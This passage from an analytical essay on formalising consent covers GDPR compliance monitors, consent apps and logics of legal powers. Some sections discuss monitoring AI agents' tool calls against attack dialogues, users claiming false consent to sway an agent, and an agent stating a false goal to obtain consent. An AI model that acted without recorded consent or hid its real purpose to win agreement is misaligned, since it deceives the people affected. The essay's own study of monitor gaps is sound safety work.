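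In practice, someone assigns the purposes by hand. With one of Basin and colleagues' tools, developers link methods (named pieces of a program) to purposes. While the program runs, the system keeps a list of the purposes of all methods in progress. It allows access to personal data only if the developers' policy permits that data for every purpose on the list and the person has consented. In their example, an event platform may read a user's email address to show a profile page if the user has agreed to that purpose or the broader purpose "functional". It may not read the user's subscriptions for that page, because the policy reserves those for recommending events.

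The tool seems to help. Sixty students in a security course built the privacy features of this platform twice, once by hand and once with the tool. With the tool they took 33 percent less time, and their applications were on average 64 percent less prone to privacy violations. The tool can catch a programmer who reads data in the wrong place, but it relies on the programmer to link each method to the right purpose. If the method that sends files to insurers is labeled "research", Ana's consent to research is enough to satisfy the rule.

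*Consent verification monitoring* uses the recipient's role instead of the purpose, treating consent for the role "advertiser" as consent to advertising. This is easier to check because organisations already assign roles to their staff. But a role is only a rough guide to purpose, since a doctor could open Ana's record to treat her or out of curiosity.

Purposes also vary in breadth. "Service improvement" includes fixing faults and speeding up a website, and "research" might or might not include testing a commercial product. A program can follow a hierarchy of purposes, but whoever draws up the hierarchy decides what "research" means in Ana's consent.

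### Consent once or consent still

Temporal logic is well suited to revocation because revocation depends on the order of events. The rule from Basin and colleagues uses "since" to handle it, as the clinic's rule does. In the table's example, Ana grants consent for research, revokes it, and the agent then shares her record for research. The table shows step by step why the weaker "once" rule misses the revocation.

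| Step | Event | Consent at some point? | Consent and no revocation since? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grant | true | true |
| 2 | revoke | true | false |
| 3 | share | true, so the rule holds | false, so the rule is broken |

The "once" condition stays true after step 1, so the weaker rule permits every later transfer, even if Ana revokes her consent.

*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) uses the weaker rule as a sample policy, which is harmless in an illustration. Arfelt and colleagues use it for Article 6(1) of the GDPR, which requires consent or another legal basis for processing, but they add a "since" rule for Article 7(3), which covers withdrawal of consent. A monitor that runs both rules catches the transfer at step 3.

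Their withdrawal rule has a different gap. It permits a use if the person has consented and not revoked, or if the organisation has at some point claimed another legal ground, such as a contract. The exception makes sense because consent is only one of several legal grounds under the GDPR. But the entry for a legal ground, like their entry for consent, doesn't specify a purpose. If the clinic claims a legal ground for using Ana's record to treat her, the rule also permits it to send the record to a research company after she withdraws her consent to research.

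Hublet and colleagues corrected two other problems in these formulas. The formulas didn't link data to the person it came from, so any user's consent could justify using it. They also let an organisation override a person's objection by claiming the same legal ground again. Hublet and colleagues' own entry for a legal ground still doesn't include a purpose.

They also replaced the ordinary "since", which treats consent as given when a consent and a revocation occur at the same step, with an "inclusive since", which treats it as revoked. This is safer when the system can't tell which came first.

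Because the rule treats each purpose separately, Ana can revoke her consent to research and keep her consent to appointment reminders. If she just tells the receptionist to stop using her data, someone has to decide which consents she means and enter a revocation for each.

### Expiry and data collected earlier

Some consents should end without anyone revoking them. Basin and colleagues' logic can attach a time limit to "since":

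G(share → (¬revoke S[0, 365 days] consent))

Now the consent must be at most a year old, and signing again restarts the year. This limit is the same for everyone, so if Ana wants her consent to end on 31 December, her entry needs its own end date. Muslim and Grégoire's system allows this by giving each instruction a validity period. Expiry also limits the harm from an unrecorded withdrawal. If a receptionist forgets to log one, a 30-day consent can permit unwanted transfers for at most 30 days.

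A withdrawal may also affect data that the organisation already holds. *Consent verification monitoring* calls a withdrawal retroactive if it ends access to data collected earlier, and non-retroactive if it affects only data collected from then on. Granting consent can also be retroactive or non-retroactive. Combining these options gives six scenarios. Suppose the clinic collects blood results from Ana in January, March and May. She grants consent in February and, in some scenarios, withdraws it in April. The table shows which results the research company may read in June in each scenario.

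| | No withdrawal | Non-retroactive withdrawal | Retroactive withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-retroactive grant | March, May | March | None |
| Retroactive grant | January, March, May | January, March | None |

In temporal logic, the difference lies in when a system evaluates the condition. The rule from Basin and colleagues evaluates it at the moment of use, so a withdrawal blocks all later use, as in the right-hand column. For a non-retroactive grant and withdrawal, the system would evaluate it at the moment of collection:

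G(use(d) → once(collect(d) ∧ (¬revoke S consent)))

*Consent verification monitoring* interprets the GDPR as letting an organisation continue to process data it collected under an earlier consent, even after the person withdraws that consent. Arfelt and colleagues hold that processing after a withdrawal is illegal unless there is another legal ground. Their reading fits Article 7(3) better. The article says that a withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, which protects what the organisation did before the withdrawal but not new uses of old data.

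Withdrawing consent, even retroactively, doesn't retrieve a copy that has already been shared. If Ana changes her mind on Thursday, Wednesday's transfer was permissible and the clinic's log contains no violation, but the company still has her record. Any later use would appear only in the company's log, if it were logged at all. The GDPR has a separate right to erasure for cases like this, and Hublet and colleagues include a rule that an organisation that erases data must notify everyone it shared the data with.

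### When a withdrawal never reaches the log

Ana's withdrawal counts even though the receptionist forgot to enter it. Dougherty and Ichikawa both hold that revoking consent doesn't require the other person to understand the revocation, let alone record it. A "since" rule is therefore only as reliable as the process for getting a person's change of mind into the log. This is especially hard for apps that record sexual consent, because people may change their minds within seconds and be unable to use a phone.

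The sexual consent app Good2Go launched in September 2014, and Apple removed it from its store within two weeks. According to ABA Journal's *Are you Good2Go, sexual consent app asks?*, the app asked users to choose between "No, Thanks", "Yes, but … we need to talk" and "I'm Good2Go", and to rate how drunk they were. The alcohol question addresses competence, but it relies on the user's own judgment, which alcohol may have impaired. The app reminded users that they could revoke consent at any time and kept a record that a court could subpoena.

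We-Consent, which followed in June 2015, recorded a video of both partners stating their names and saying "yes". Fortune (2015) reported that the app added the time and place, encrypted the video and stored it offline, and that only the police, a university disciplinary body or someone with a subpoena could unlock it.

LegalFling, an app from the Dutch company LegalThings, tried to cover more of the scope of consent. Its co-founder Arnold Daniels told Fortune (2018) that a simple "yes" isn't enough and that people should set clear boundaries. The app stored agreements on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter.

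Published descriptions differ on how LegalFling users could withdraw consent. Breaker's *An Open Letter From All Women to Sexual Consent App LegalFling* quotes the company's website as telling users that they always revoke consent verbally and "never use the app to revoke consent." But Complex quotes the company's FAQ, which mentions withdrawing consent "going forward", and Vice describes revoking "with a tap" as a feature of the app.

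If withdrawal is only verbal, the log can never contain *revoke*, so the "since" and "once" rules both permit whatever happens after the first tap. A button makes a logged withdrawal possible, but Vice points out that someone would have to stop, find their phone and swipe in the middle of sex. A planned "panic button" in another app, uConsent, would have the same problem. ABA Journal's *Proving consent* quotes Mary Anne Franks, who argues that a person who can coerce someone into sex can also coerce them into using the app. Such a person could presumably also keep the other person from using it to withdraw.

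The law doesn't require people to use the app to withdraw consent. A criminal defence lawyer told MEL Magazine that someone could give consent in the app and then withdraw it verbally. Lawyers interviewed in The Independent's *Why consent apps don't work, according to criminal lawyers* agree that continuing after a withdrawal would be a criminal offence. They also raise a problem of scope, since a couple may agree to one act in the app and then change their plans.

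An incomplete log can therefore do harm, because a temporal logic monitor treats *revoke* as false at every step where nobody logged it, and so treats consent as continuing. *Consent verification monitoring* is based on a logic in which a missing fact is unknown instead of false. This represents the missing information more accurately, but a system that has to allow or block an act still needs a rule for what to do when a fact is unknown.

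People who read the log can make the same mistake. Vice notes that if someone revokes consent in LegalFling, the original agreement remains in an earlier block. A "since" rule would handle that correctly, but a juror who sees the original "yes" may in effect apply a "once" rule. *Unresolved Issues for Affirmative Consent Applications* (Lewis, 2015) discusses a sexual assault case involving students at a New Hampshire boarding school. The defence pointed to the accuser's earlier friendliness and treated her acceptance of an invitation to a roof as consent to everything that followed. Lewis argues that a "yes" in an app would probably have damaged her credibility further.

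### What an audit of the GDPR can cover

Data protection is an easier setting, because the organisation's own systems carry out most of the acts that matter. Arfelt and colleagues went through the GDPR's 99 articles to find requirements a monitor could check. They set aside articles that concern governments and regulators, concern how organisations run themselves, or need human interpretation. The remaining rules require one observable action in response to another, such as granting a request for access within 30 days.

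Their division closely matches the five validity conditions. The provisions they leave to interpretation include the rules on clear requests for consent and transparent information (informed), on children's consent (competent), on whether consent is freely given (uncoerced) and on purpose limitation (within scope). They turn only the right to withdraw consent (unrevoked) into a formula that a monitor can check. Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but they group that article with general provisions that have no bearing on whether a particular organisation complies. A monitor built this way treats each logged consent as meeting the definition.

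Even a precise formula can be impossible to monitor. The GDPR limits how long organisations may store data, so a formula could require that the clinic eventually delete whatever it collects. No finite log can violate that formula, because the clinic might still delete the data later. Requiring that the clinic eventually use whatever it collects has the same problem, and is also too strict, since organisations can have good reason to collect data they may never use. For example, an airline asks passengers for an emergency contact but normally never needs it.

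Arfelt and colleagues tested their method on a log from the Dreyer Foundation, a Danish organisation that awards grants to projects in law and architecture. The log contained 12,151 events from 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. Its entries had names such as "Application received" and "Review", so the researchers first translated them into legally relevant actions. They treated "Application received" as consent, because nobody could submit the form without ticking a consent box.

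The monitor then found 17 violations almost instantly:

- In seven cases, the foundation had an applicant's account number before it approved the application.
- In one case, it paid out money although the log contained no approval.
- In eight cases, it failed to delete an application that the applicant had retracted.
- In one case, it logged the last payment after marking the application as complete.

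All 17 break the rules as written, though some are trivial. The log predates the GDPR, so the foundation had no duty to comply with it at the time. Finding these cases by hand among 12,151 events would have been tedious.

None of the 17 could involve withdrawn consent, because the translation treats a retracted application as a request for deletion and so has no entry for revocation. The audit therefore shows that monitors can find violations in a real log, but it did not test the "since" part of the withdrawal rule.

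Hublet and colleagues moved from auditing to enforcement. They adapted three web applications, including a health record manager, to track each piece of user input through the program. If Ana's blood results affect a number on somebody's screen, that counts as a use of her results, and the enforcer can block it. The enforcer can only observe consent events, because otherwise it could satisfy the rule by creating them. Ordinary requests took less than 75 milliseconds. On a public tracker of GDPR fines, 66 percent of violations involve articles that the system at least partly covers. Hublet and colleagues present this figure as a rough upper estimate of the system's coverage.

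Their consent events need careful interpretation, though, because users set their preferences in a browser extension, which then logs consent automatically whenever they submit a form. If Ana once allowed "analytics" for a field on a website, the extension logs a new consent each time she fills it in, even when she enters something she would rather keep private.

Translating the law into logic is also easy to get wrong. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić found an error in an existing formal version of the GDPR. Its formula for Article 7(1), which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate consent, imposed this duty only if the consent and the processing happened at the same moment. Legal experts had checked the formula, but nobody had documented exactly what its terms meant.

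### Checking an AI agent's tool calls

AI agents are harder to monitor because they choose their own actions and take instructions in ordinary language. Kahani, Barati and Addae built a monitor called C-Trace that sits between an agent and its tools (*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, 2026). One test agent is a shopping assistant that can look up customers, issue refunds and send marketing emails.

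C-Trace records six kinds of event: user messages, agent messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and requests for erasure. It labels events with their purposes and the types of personal data they contain, then applies rules on consent, purpose, data minimization and erasure. It can let an event through, remove unnecessary data from it or block it.

The consent rule requires every event that processes personal data to follow a consent event for the same purpose, unless the policy exempts that purpose as a legitimate interest. In the shopping example, customer support is exempt but marketing isn't. If a user writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday", the monitor ignores the claim, because only the application's own consent form or ledger can create a consent event. This prevents users from persuading the agent to act on consent that the application never recorded.

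Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four agents, with 400 attack dialogues for each. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model by current standards, and configured it never to refuse, so that the results would measure the monitor and not the model's own refusals. With no monitor, the agents often acted without consent, in up to 100 percent of the relevant dialogues. Microsoft's Presidio, which recognises personal data but doesn't keep track of the conversation, stopped hardly any of these violations.

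With perfectly accurate data labels, C-Trace blocked every violation and no legitimate request. That mainly confirms that the program applies its rules correctly. The more informative test introduced errors into the labels:

| Share of data labels missing | Consent violations that got through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5–10% |
| 25% | 12–28% |
| 50% | 37–53% |

The ranges cover the four agents. If the monitor fails to recognise an email address as personal data, it doesn't apply the consent rule to that address. Adding false labels at a rate of 10 percent made the monitor stop up to 16 percent of legitimate dialogues.

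These errors affected only the labels for types of data, so the results don't measure how well the monitor handles a wrong purpose, which is the harder part of scope. Another result suggests that this could matter. A language model that had the text of the GDPR, but not the monitor's rules, independently judged 251 violations. Its judgments matched the study's own test for violations in 99 percent of data minimization cases but only 71 percent of consent cases. Kahani and colleagues attribute the lower figure to real ambiguity about when new consent is needed to use a support channel for another purpose.

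The consent rule is a "once" rule. It requires an earlier consent event but has no condition about withdrawal. None of the six kinds of event is a revocation. Suppose a customer agrees to marketing on Monday and tells the shop on Tuesday to stop. If the agent sends her a marketing email on Wednesday, the email still satisfies the consent rule. Consent events include a value for "yes", so an application might log Tuesday's message as a consent event with the value "no", but Monday's "yes" would still satisfy the rule.

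The erasure rule comes closest to handling withdrawal. After a customer asks the company to delete her data, the agent may not disclose her identity again. But the rule doesn't cover a customer who wants to keep her account and only stop the emails, because she hasn't asked for deletion. Kahani and colleagues also wrote their policy in two other languages and confirmed that all three versions gave the same results on hundreds of traces, but this comparison can't reveal a condition that all three lack.

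The omission would be easy to repair. C-Trace already keeps the conversation history, so it needs only a revocation event and the "since" rule from Basin and colleagues. The application would also have to give customers a way to create that event, and a message such as "please stop emailing me" would have to count as a revocation. A monitor that ignores unsupported claims of consent can reasonably accept claims of withdrawal more readily, because wrongly blocking a marketing email does little harm.

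### What the monitors check and what they assume

| System | Informed | Competent | Uncoerced | Within scope | Unrevoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basin and colleagues' rule | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes | Checks purpose, from developers' labels | Checks |
| Arfelt and colleagues | Checks only that the organisation sent information | Assumes | Assumes | Checks class of data | Has a rule, but the audited log had no revocations |
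| *Consent verification monitoring* | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes | Checks class of data, recipient's role and time of collection | Checks, retroactively or not |
| Hublet and colleagues' web system | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes | Checks item of data and purpose | Checks |
| Muslim and Grégoire | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes | Checks clinician, record and dates | Checks |
| Kahani and colleagues | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes | Checks purpose and type of data | Doesn't check, apart from erasure |

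A consent monitor checks scope and revocation by comparing log entries, so its result depends on someone having entered the right purpose and logged any withdrawal.

The Dreyer Foundation's consent box shows what "assumes" can involve. Applicants had to tick it to apply for a grant, but it covered only the processing needed to consider their application, so few had reason to object. If the box had also signed them up for advertising, it would have been doubtful whether they agreed freely, but the log would still have contained "Application received" and the monitor would still have counted that entry as consent.

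## Consent in formal models of agents and norms

The monitors described above treat every logged consent as valid and check only what happens afterwards. Research on multi-agent systems could go further, because its models also describe the people and programs involved, what they owe each other, and how an agreement changes those obligations.

A normative multi-agent system is a group of software agents and people in which the software agents explicitly store permissions, prohibitions and commitments and can reason about them. The agent at Ana's clinic, for instance, would store the ban on sending her record as an item it can look up, update or decide to break. Alcaraz describes an architecture by Kollingbaum and Norman in which forbidden actions are labelled but stay available to the agent. The agent breaks a norm only when it can't comply with all of them.

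Consent changes the norms. Before Ana agrees, the clinic has a duty not to send her record, and afterwards it doesn't. Standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation and permission, can express each position but not the change from one to the other. *The Order of Physical Law* (2025) points out that any change in the rules has to come from outside that logic.

### Consent as a power

The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld described this step in 1913. He found that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things, and he paired each with a position held by the other party.

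| Right | Other party's position | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-right | Duty | Ana has a claim that the clinic doesn't send her record, so the clinic has a duty not to |
| Privilege | No-claim | After Ana consents, the clinic may send the record, and she has no claim against it |
| Power | Liability | Ana can cancel the clinic's duty by consenting |
| Immunity | Disability | The receptionist can't cancel that duty for her |

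"Liability" here means only that someone else can change your position, and the change may be welcome. Krog's *Consent, its modalities, dynamics and record-keeping* likewise describes consent in data protection as a legal power to grant, refuse or terminate permission.

Markovich (2019) stresses in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* that each of these relations holds between two particular parties. In an example from Hohfeld, X owns a salad and promises Y never to eat it. X then has a duty to Y, and to nobody else, not to eat the salad. Similarly, Ana's consent cancels only a duty that the clinic owes to her. If her record mentions her brother's illness, any duty the clinic owes to him remains.

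In Markovich's notation, O with the subscript clinic→Ana means that the clinic has a duty to Ana, and E means "sees to it that". Applied to Ana, the account of power becomes:

Ana has the power to consent ↔ □(E<sub>Ana</sub> agreed → ¬O<sub>clinic→Ana</sub> E<sub>clinic</sub> ¬sent)

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", and □ means "necessarily". Ana has the power if, in every possible situation, her agreement leaves the clinic with no duty to withhold the record.

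"Necessarily" is too strong here. If there is even one possible situation in which Ana signs while sedated and the clinic's duty remains, the right-hand side is false, and the formula implies that she lacks the power to consent even when she is wide awake. Reading "agreed" as "validly agreed" avoids this, but then the formula assumes validity. Markovich does something similar, reading the sentences in these formulas as facts that a court has already established. That suits a theory of law, but it leaves out the step that the clinic finds difficult, which is establishing whether Ana's consent was valid.

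Markovich also admits that the formula allows trivial powers. Ana counts as having the power to cancel the clinic's duty to keep the record private even if the clinic never had that duty.

### Formalizing Ana's consent

*Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences* (Dong and Roy, 2021) avoids both problems. It gives each legal act a precondition, and its preferred definition counts something as a power only if it would change the other party's position.

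In one of their examples, the precondition for a parking officer, John, to issue a ticket is that a car is parked with no permit on display. The effect is that the driver has a duty to pay a fine. John's superior, Mary, can cancel the ticket, which restores everyone's original position.

Ana's consent fits this pattern:

- Precondition of consenting: informed ∧ competent ∧ uncoerced
- Before she consents: O<sub>clinic→Ana</sub> Do<sub>clinic</sub> ¬sent
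- Her power: ⟨Ana, consent⟩ ¬O<sub>clinic→Ana</sub> Do<sub>clinic</sub> ¬sent

"Do" means the same as Markovich's E, and ∧ means "and". The last line means that Ana is able to consent and that, once she does, the clinic no longer has its duty. If she is sedated, the precondition is false and so is the last line. She can still write her name on the form, but in this model that doesn't count as consenting.

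Dong and Roy derive duties from a ranking of possible outcomes. Roughly, the clinic has a duty to do something if it does that thing in all the highest-ranked outcomes. Before Ana consents, outcomes where the clinic doesn't send her record rank above those where it does. When Dong and Roy model a purchase, they reverse the ranking, since the buyer now has to pay. If we did that here, Ana's consent would oblige the clinic to send her record. Consent should leave the clinic free to send it or not, so the update has to put outcomes of both kinds at the top.

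Withdrawal is another act, which makes "not sent" the only top-ranked option again. It needs no precondition, since the clinic should respect a refusal even from someone too drowsy to agree. To capture the scope of consent, the atom *sent* has to stand for sending this record to this company for this purpose.

So the logic can express all five conditions, but Dong and Roy's examples concern parking and shopping, and an engineer would have to add the conditions. Someone would also have to tell the program whether *competent* is true at a given time.

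### Lacking a power and breaking a rule

Markovich follows the logician David Makinson in contrasting a lack of permission with a lack of power. If you do something without permission, you can expect a sanction, but if you try to exercise a power you don't have, nothing happens. Markovich could sign a statement in front of witnesses purporting to transfer Trump Tower to the reader, and the reader would still not own it.

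Someone can also have a power without permission to use it. Dong and Roy describe a person who hires an agent to buy household supplies for no more than 500 euros. The agent spends 600. That breaks the agent's contract, but under German law the sale is generally valid and the employer owes the shop the full amount, unless the shop colluded with the agent or should have known about the limit. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) explains that eFLINT, a programming language for norms, keeps power separate from both permission and physical ability.

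The sedated Ana is in the same position as Markovich with Trump Tower. She breaks no rule by signing, but her signature doesn't cancel the clinic's duty, so the clinic breaks a rule when it sends her record on Wednesday. A program that looks for forbidden acts would find none on Monday. In the case where the receptionist lies to Ana, the lie on Monday is also a forbidden act, but the signature is not.

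Competence and intention both fit this account. Markovich notes that several legal systems have separate terms for the ability to have rights and the ability to change them. Young children have rights, but they can't sell a house or sign away a claim. According to *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018), Hohfeld ties power to deliberate choice. So if Ana signs a pile of papers without deciding to share anything, she has the power to consent but hasn't used it.

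Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, combine these ideas with a knowledge operator. In one of their formulas, if somebody unavoidably has access to information about you, as Ana's doctor does, you have a power to forbid them from giving anyone else access. In another, whoever controls the system has a duty to let you know whether a particular person has access.

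Under these formulas, the clinic owes Ana an answer about who can see her record, but her understanding isn't a condition of her agreement, as valid consent requires. The formulas also leave out the context in which someone uses the information, so they can't distinguish consent to research from consent to marketing.

### Singh's nine criteria

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) argues that AI researchers have used consent without representing what it means. In one example, a software agent wants to post a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice's permission isn't enough, because the post affects the friends too.

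Singh proposes nine criteria for valid consent and groups them using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. For Habermas, anyone who communicates makes three claims: that what they say is true, that they have the appropriate beliefs and intentions, and that the communication is justified in its social context.

| Kind of validity | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | The consent-giver communicates the consent observably |
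| Objective | Free will | Nobody coerces the consent-giver |
| Subjective | Truth | The consent-giver's relevant beliefs are true and complete |
| Subjective | Capacity | The consent-giver is mentally fit |
| Subjective | Cognition | The consent-giver has the right beliefs and intends to consent |
| Subjective | Attention | The consent-giver is actually using their mental faculties |
| Practical | Statutes | The consent-giver meets legal requirements, such as a minimum age |
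| Practical | Power | The consent-receiver does not subjugate the consent-giver |
| Practical | Honesty | The consent-receiver does not mislead the consent-giver |

The list usefully separates truth from honesty. If the receptionist lies to Ana about who owns the research company, Ana's consent fails on both, but if the receptionist is honestly mistaken, it fails only on truth. Separating capacity from attention also helps to describe the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, whose problem was probably attention.

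Some of the criteria are very demanding. Hardly anybody has complete beliefs about even the relevant facts of a medical procedure, and few people give a permission request their full attention. Listing free will alongside visibility is also odd, because nobody can observe what would have followed a refusal.

Nearly all of the nine criteria concern whether the consent-giver is informed, competent and uncoerced, which the monitors assume without checking. Most monitors do check scope, but it appears only in Singh's remark that consent means forgoing moral objections to the other party "acting as specified". None of the criteria concerns withdrawal.

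Singh presented this research agenda as a "Blue Sky" paper at the AI conference AAAI. The paper sets out open problems, such as how to verify that an agent respects the absence of consent, and how an agent could ask for consent explicitly without becoming tedious. It contains no procedure that an agent could use to test any of the criteria.

### A consent with five parts

A model with algorithms followed three years later. Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, define consent as an action that removes the normative consequences of infringing a norm that protects someone's resources. A resource can be a photo, a car or a person's data. They represent each consent as a tuple, a list with a fixed order:

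⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩

G is the consent-giver, R is the consent-receiver, N is the set of norms they agree on, g is the goal that R states, and t is the action that R wants to take. Changing any of these creates a new consent.

When R asks for consent, N must contain at least one authorisation and one commitment. The authorisation lets R take the action while certain conditions hold, and can include an expiry condition. The commitment obliges R to achieve the stated goal once R has taken the action. The parties can add other norms. For example, someone who lends a friend a car to move house might forbid parking it in the friend's dangerous neighbourhood.

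Each consent is in one of seven states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties haven't settled the norms |
| Deferred | They failed to agree |
| Active | They agreed, and the norms apply |
| Unrealised | The authorisation expired before R used it |
| Renegotiate | One of them withdrew |
| Honoured | They fulfilled all the norms, and R achieved the stated goal |
| Violated | Someone broke at least one of the norms |

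Only Negotiating and Active lead to other states. A consent that reaches any of the other five stays there.

### Facebook's photo tags

Apeiron and colleagues apply the model to a case from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The first version of Facebook's Tag Suggestions identified people's faces in photos and suggested their names. Facebook allegedly stored biometric data from the photos without consent, which an Illinois law prohibits.

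In the model, the user owns a photo and an account. Facebook starts out with three prohibitions: it may not scan the photo, store biometric data from it or delete the account. The user then gives this consent:

- Consent: ⟨user, Facebook, {authorisation, commitment}, suggest a tag, scan the photo⟩
- Authorisation: Facebook may scan the photo once the user has uploaded it, unless the user deletes the account.
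- Commitment: once Facebook has scanned the photo, it will suggest a tag.

The consent lifts the prohibition on scanning but not the one on storing biometric data. If Facebook stores the data anyway, the model identifies a norm violation.

Apeiron and colleagues treat scanning and storing as separate actions, so their model can distinguish the user's agreement to scanning from agreement to storage. This improves on a single atom called *consent*, which can't represent that difference. But their definition lets one action have several effects, so a programmer could also describe a single action that scans the photo and stores the data, and consent to that action would permit both.

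The example also leaves out most of the people whose faces Facebook scans. For simplicity, the model assumes that each resource has one owner, and the photo belongs to the user who uploads it. If Alice uploads a picture of five friends, Facebook has to ask only Alice. *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) lists consent from several people as future work and gives group photos as an example.

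### Four algorithms

Four algorithms put the model to work:

1. The ownership check finds out whom R needs to ask. If R owns the resource, or already has an authorisation from the owner for the action, the answer is nobody.
2. The request creates a consent in the Negotiating state and calls a function named "negotiate". If the function returns "success", the agreed norms go into the consent, which becomes Active. Otherwise it becomes Deferred.
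3. The main procedure runs the ownership check. If R needs to ask someone, the procedure chooses a goal for R to state and makes the request. It then reports whether R has consent to act.
4. The status update goes through the Active consents and tests each one in a fixed order. It looks for expiry before use, then for a broken norm, then for whether the parties have fulfilled all the norms, and finally for a withdrawal.

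Apeiron and colleagues work through nine short cases. In one, Facebook asks to scan a photo to suggest a tag and collect biometric data, and the user accepts only the tag. If Facebook agrees to that limit, the consent becomes Active. If it insists on collecting the data, the consent becomes Deferred and Facebook may not scan the photo at all.

### What happens inside "negotiate"

Apeiron and colleagues deliberately leave open how "negotiate" works so that the model suits many settings. The negotiation can be a long conversation or an ordinary request on a website, so the function could return "success" as soon as someone clicks a button.

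It would return "success" for Ana whether she understood the form, was sedated or had just been threatened by her manager, and no later step checks how she came to agree.

Apeiron and colleagues say they follow the hybrid view that consent requires both a mental state and an outward act. But they also require the outward act to be sufficient, so that nobody can escape blame by appealing to a private change of mind. That makes consent easier to verify, but in practice the model uses a behavioural view. The tuple includes the receiver's stated goal but nothing about what the giver believes, wants or fears.

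### A withdrawal that comes too late in the code

The status update registers a withdrawal only when a particular atom is true. Apeiron and colleagues assume that this atom becomes true whenever someone withdraws, but if the receptionist forgets to enter Ana's change of mind, the atom stays false and her consent stays Active.

The order of the tests causes a further problem even when the system records the withdrawal. Suppose Ana agrees to a diabetes study on Monday and withdraws on Tuesday, but the status update doesn't run until Thursday. On Wednesday the agent runs the ownership check, finds the authorisation still in place and sends her record. The researchers finish the study that evening. Thursday's update finds that no norm has expired or been broken and that the clinic has achieved its stated goal, so it marks the consent as Honoured without testing for withdrawal.

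Testing for withdrawal first wouldn't solve this. If the clinic broke a norm on Monday and Ana withdrew on Tuesday because of it, the consent's status would end up as Renegotiate and no longer show the violation. The update uses only what is true now, but the correct status depends on which event came first. A temporal-logic monitor with a "since" rule can use that order.

A commitment counts as broken as soon as R has taken the action and the goal isn't yet true. An update that runs after Facebook scans a photo but just before it suggests a tag therefore permanently marks the consent as Violated. Giving the commitment a deadline would fix this.

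### Permission for one purpose, used for another

Suppose Ana has authorised the clinic to send her record to a company for a diabetes study, and the clinic now wants to send it to the same company for marketing. The ownership check takes the action as input but not the goal, so it finds an authorisation. The main procedure then returns a result of consent, and no one asks Ana about the new purpose.

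This conflicts with Apeiron and colleagues' own requirement that a different goal needs a new consent. In principle, a simple fix would be to pass the goal to the ownership check and compare it with the goal in the existing consent. The program would still have to rely on the goal the clinic gives it.

The commitment doesn't limit the purpose either, because it obliges the clinic to achieve the stated goal but not to avoid other goals. A company that carries out the diabetes study has fulfilled its commitment even if it also sells Ana's data to an insurer. If it cancels the study after receiving her record, it has broken the commitment, although Ana may not mind. To limit the purpose, the parties must add a prohibition on other uses. Apeiron and colleagues allow for this, but the ownership check tests only for an authorisation, so at best the status update would detect the misuse afterwards.

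### Can the model detect deception?

Apeiron and colleagues claim that the model can be used to identify insincere consent and deception, and to determine who is culpable. The best support for this claim is the step in the main procedure where an agent chooses which goal to state. The agent can state a goal other than the one it has, so the model can *represent* a lie.

Detecting a hidden goal is harder, because the consent-giver sees only the stated goal and the status update checks only whether the receiver achieved it. Imagine that Facebook says it wants to suggest tags but really wants to train a face recognition system. If it scans the photo and suggests a tag, the consent is Honoured. The model would register a violation if Facebook also performed a recorded action that the norms forbid, such as storing biometric data. But the same action would be a violation if Facebook had been sincere,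 so it doesn't show that the stated goal was false.

The reverse error is possible too. In one of the nine cases, Facebook scans a photo but doesn't suggest a tag. The model correctly classifies this as a broken commitment, but Facebook might have lied about its plans or its software might have crashed. None of the nine cases includes an agent that misstates its goal or someone who says yes without meaning it.

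The claim is therefore too strong. The model can represent a receiver who lies and can detect broken promises when the relevant events are recorded, but it can't distinguish a lie from a failure or identify a successful lie. It also can't represent insincerity by the consent-giver. Apeiron's other paper from the same year treats the severity of violations and a system for assigning blame as open questions.

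### Simulating the model

A master's thesis from Utrecht University, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, used the consent model in agent-based simulations of resource sharing. The simulations used three agent personas and varied how sensitive agents were to consent, to study the effects on each persona and on the system as a whole. The thesis also concluded, from a separate feasibility test, that large language models can internalise the model and reason about it.

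That is evidence that software agents can use the model. Apeiron plans a user study to find out whether the model also matches people's judgments about consent. For valid consent, a useful test would include agents that agree because of a lie or a threat, and would measure how often the model treats their agreement as binding.

### Comparing the models

The table also includes a record for robots from *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The record lists the person consenting, the permitted actions, the places where the robot may perform them, a start and end time, any exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the consent on, which it may not do by default.

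A condition is "represented" if the model has an explicit place for it, even if someone has to supply the facts. It is "assumed" if the model relies on it without testing it, and "absent" if it plays no part in the model.

| Model | Informed | Competent | Uncoerced | Within scope | Unrevoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markovich's logic of powers | Absent | Assumed, as part of having the power | Absent | Represented, by the act the duty concerns | Represented, if withdrawal is a further power |
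| Dong and Roy's logic, as applied to Ana | Represented, as a precondition | Represented, as a precondition | Represented, as a precondition | Represented, by the choice of atom | Represented, as a further act |
| Markovich and colleagues' privacy logic | Absent as a condition of consent | Absent | Absent | Represented for information and recipient, absent for purpose | Represented, as a power to forbid sharing |
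| Singh's criteria | Represented | Represented | Represented | Assumed | Absent |
| Apeiron and colleagues' model | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Represented, but the check before acting ignores purpose | Represented, but tested last |
| Six-part robot record | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Represented, except for purpose | Absent, apart from an end time |

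## How an agent that optimizes for recorded consent goes wrong

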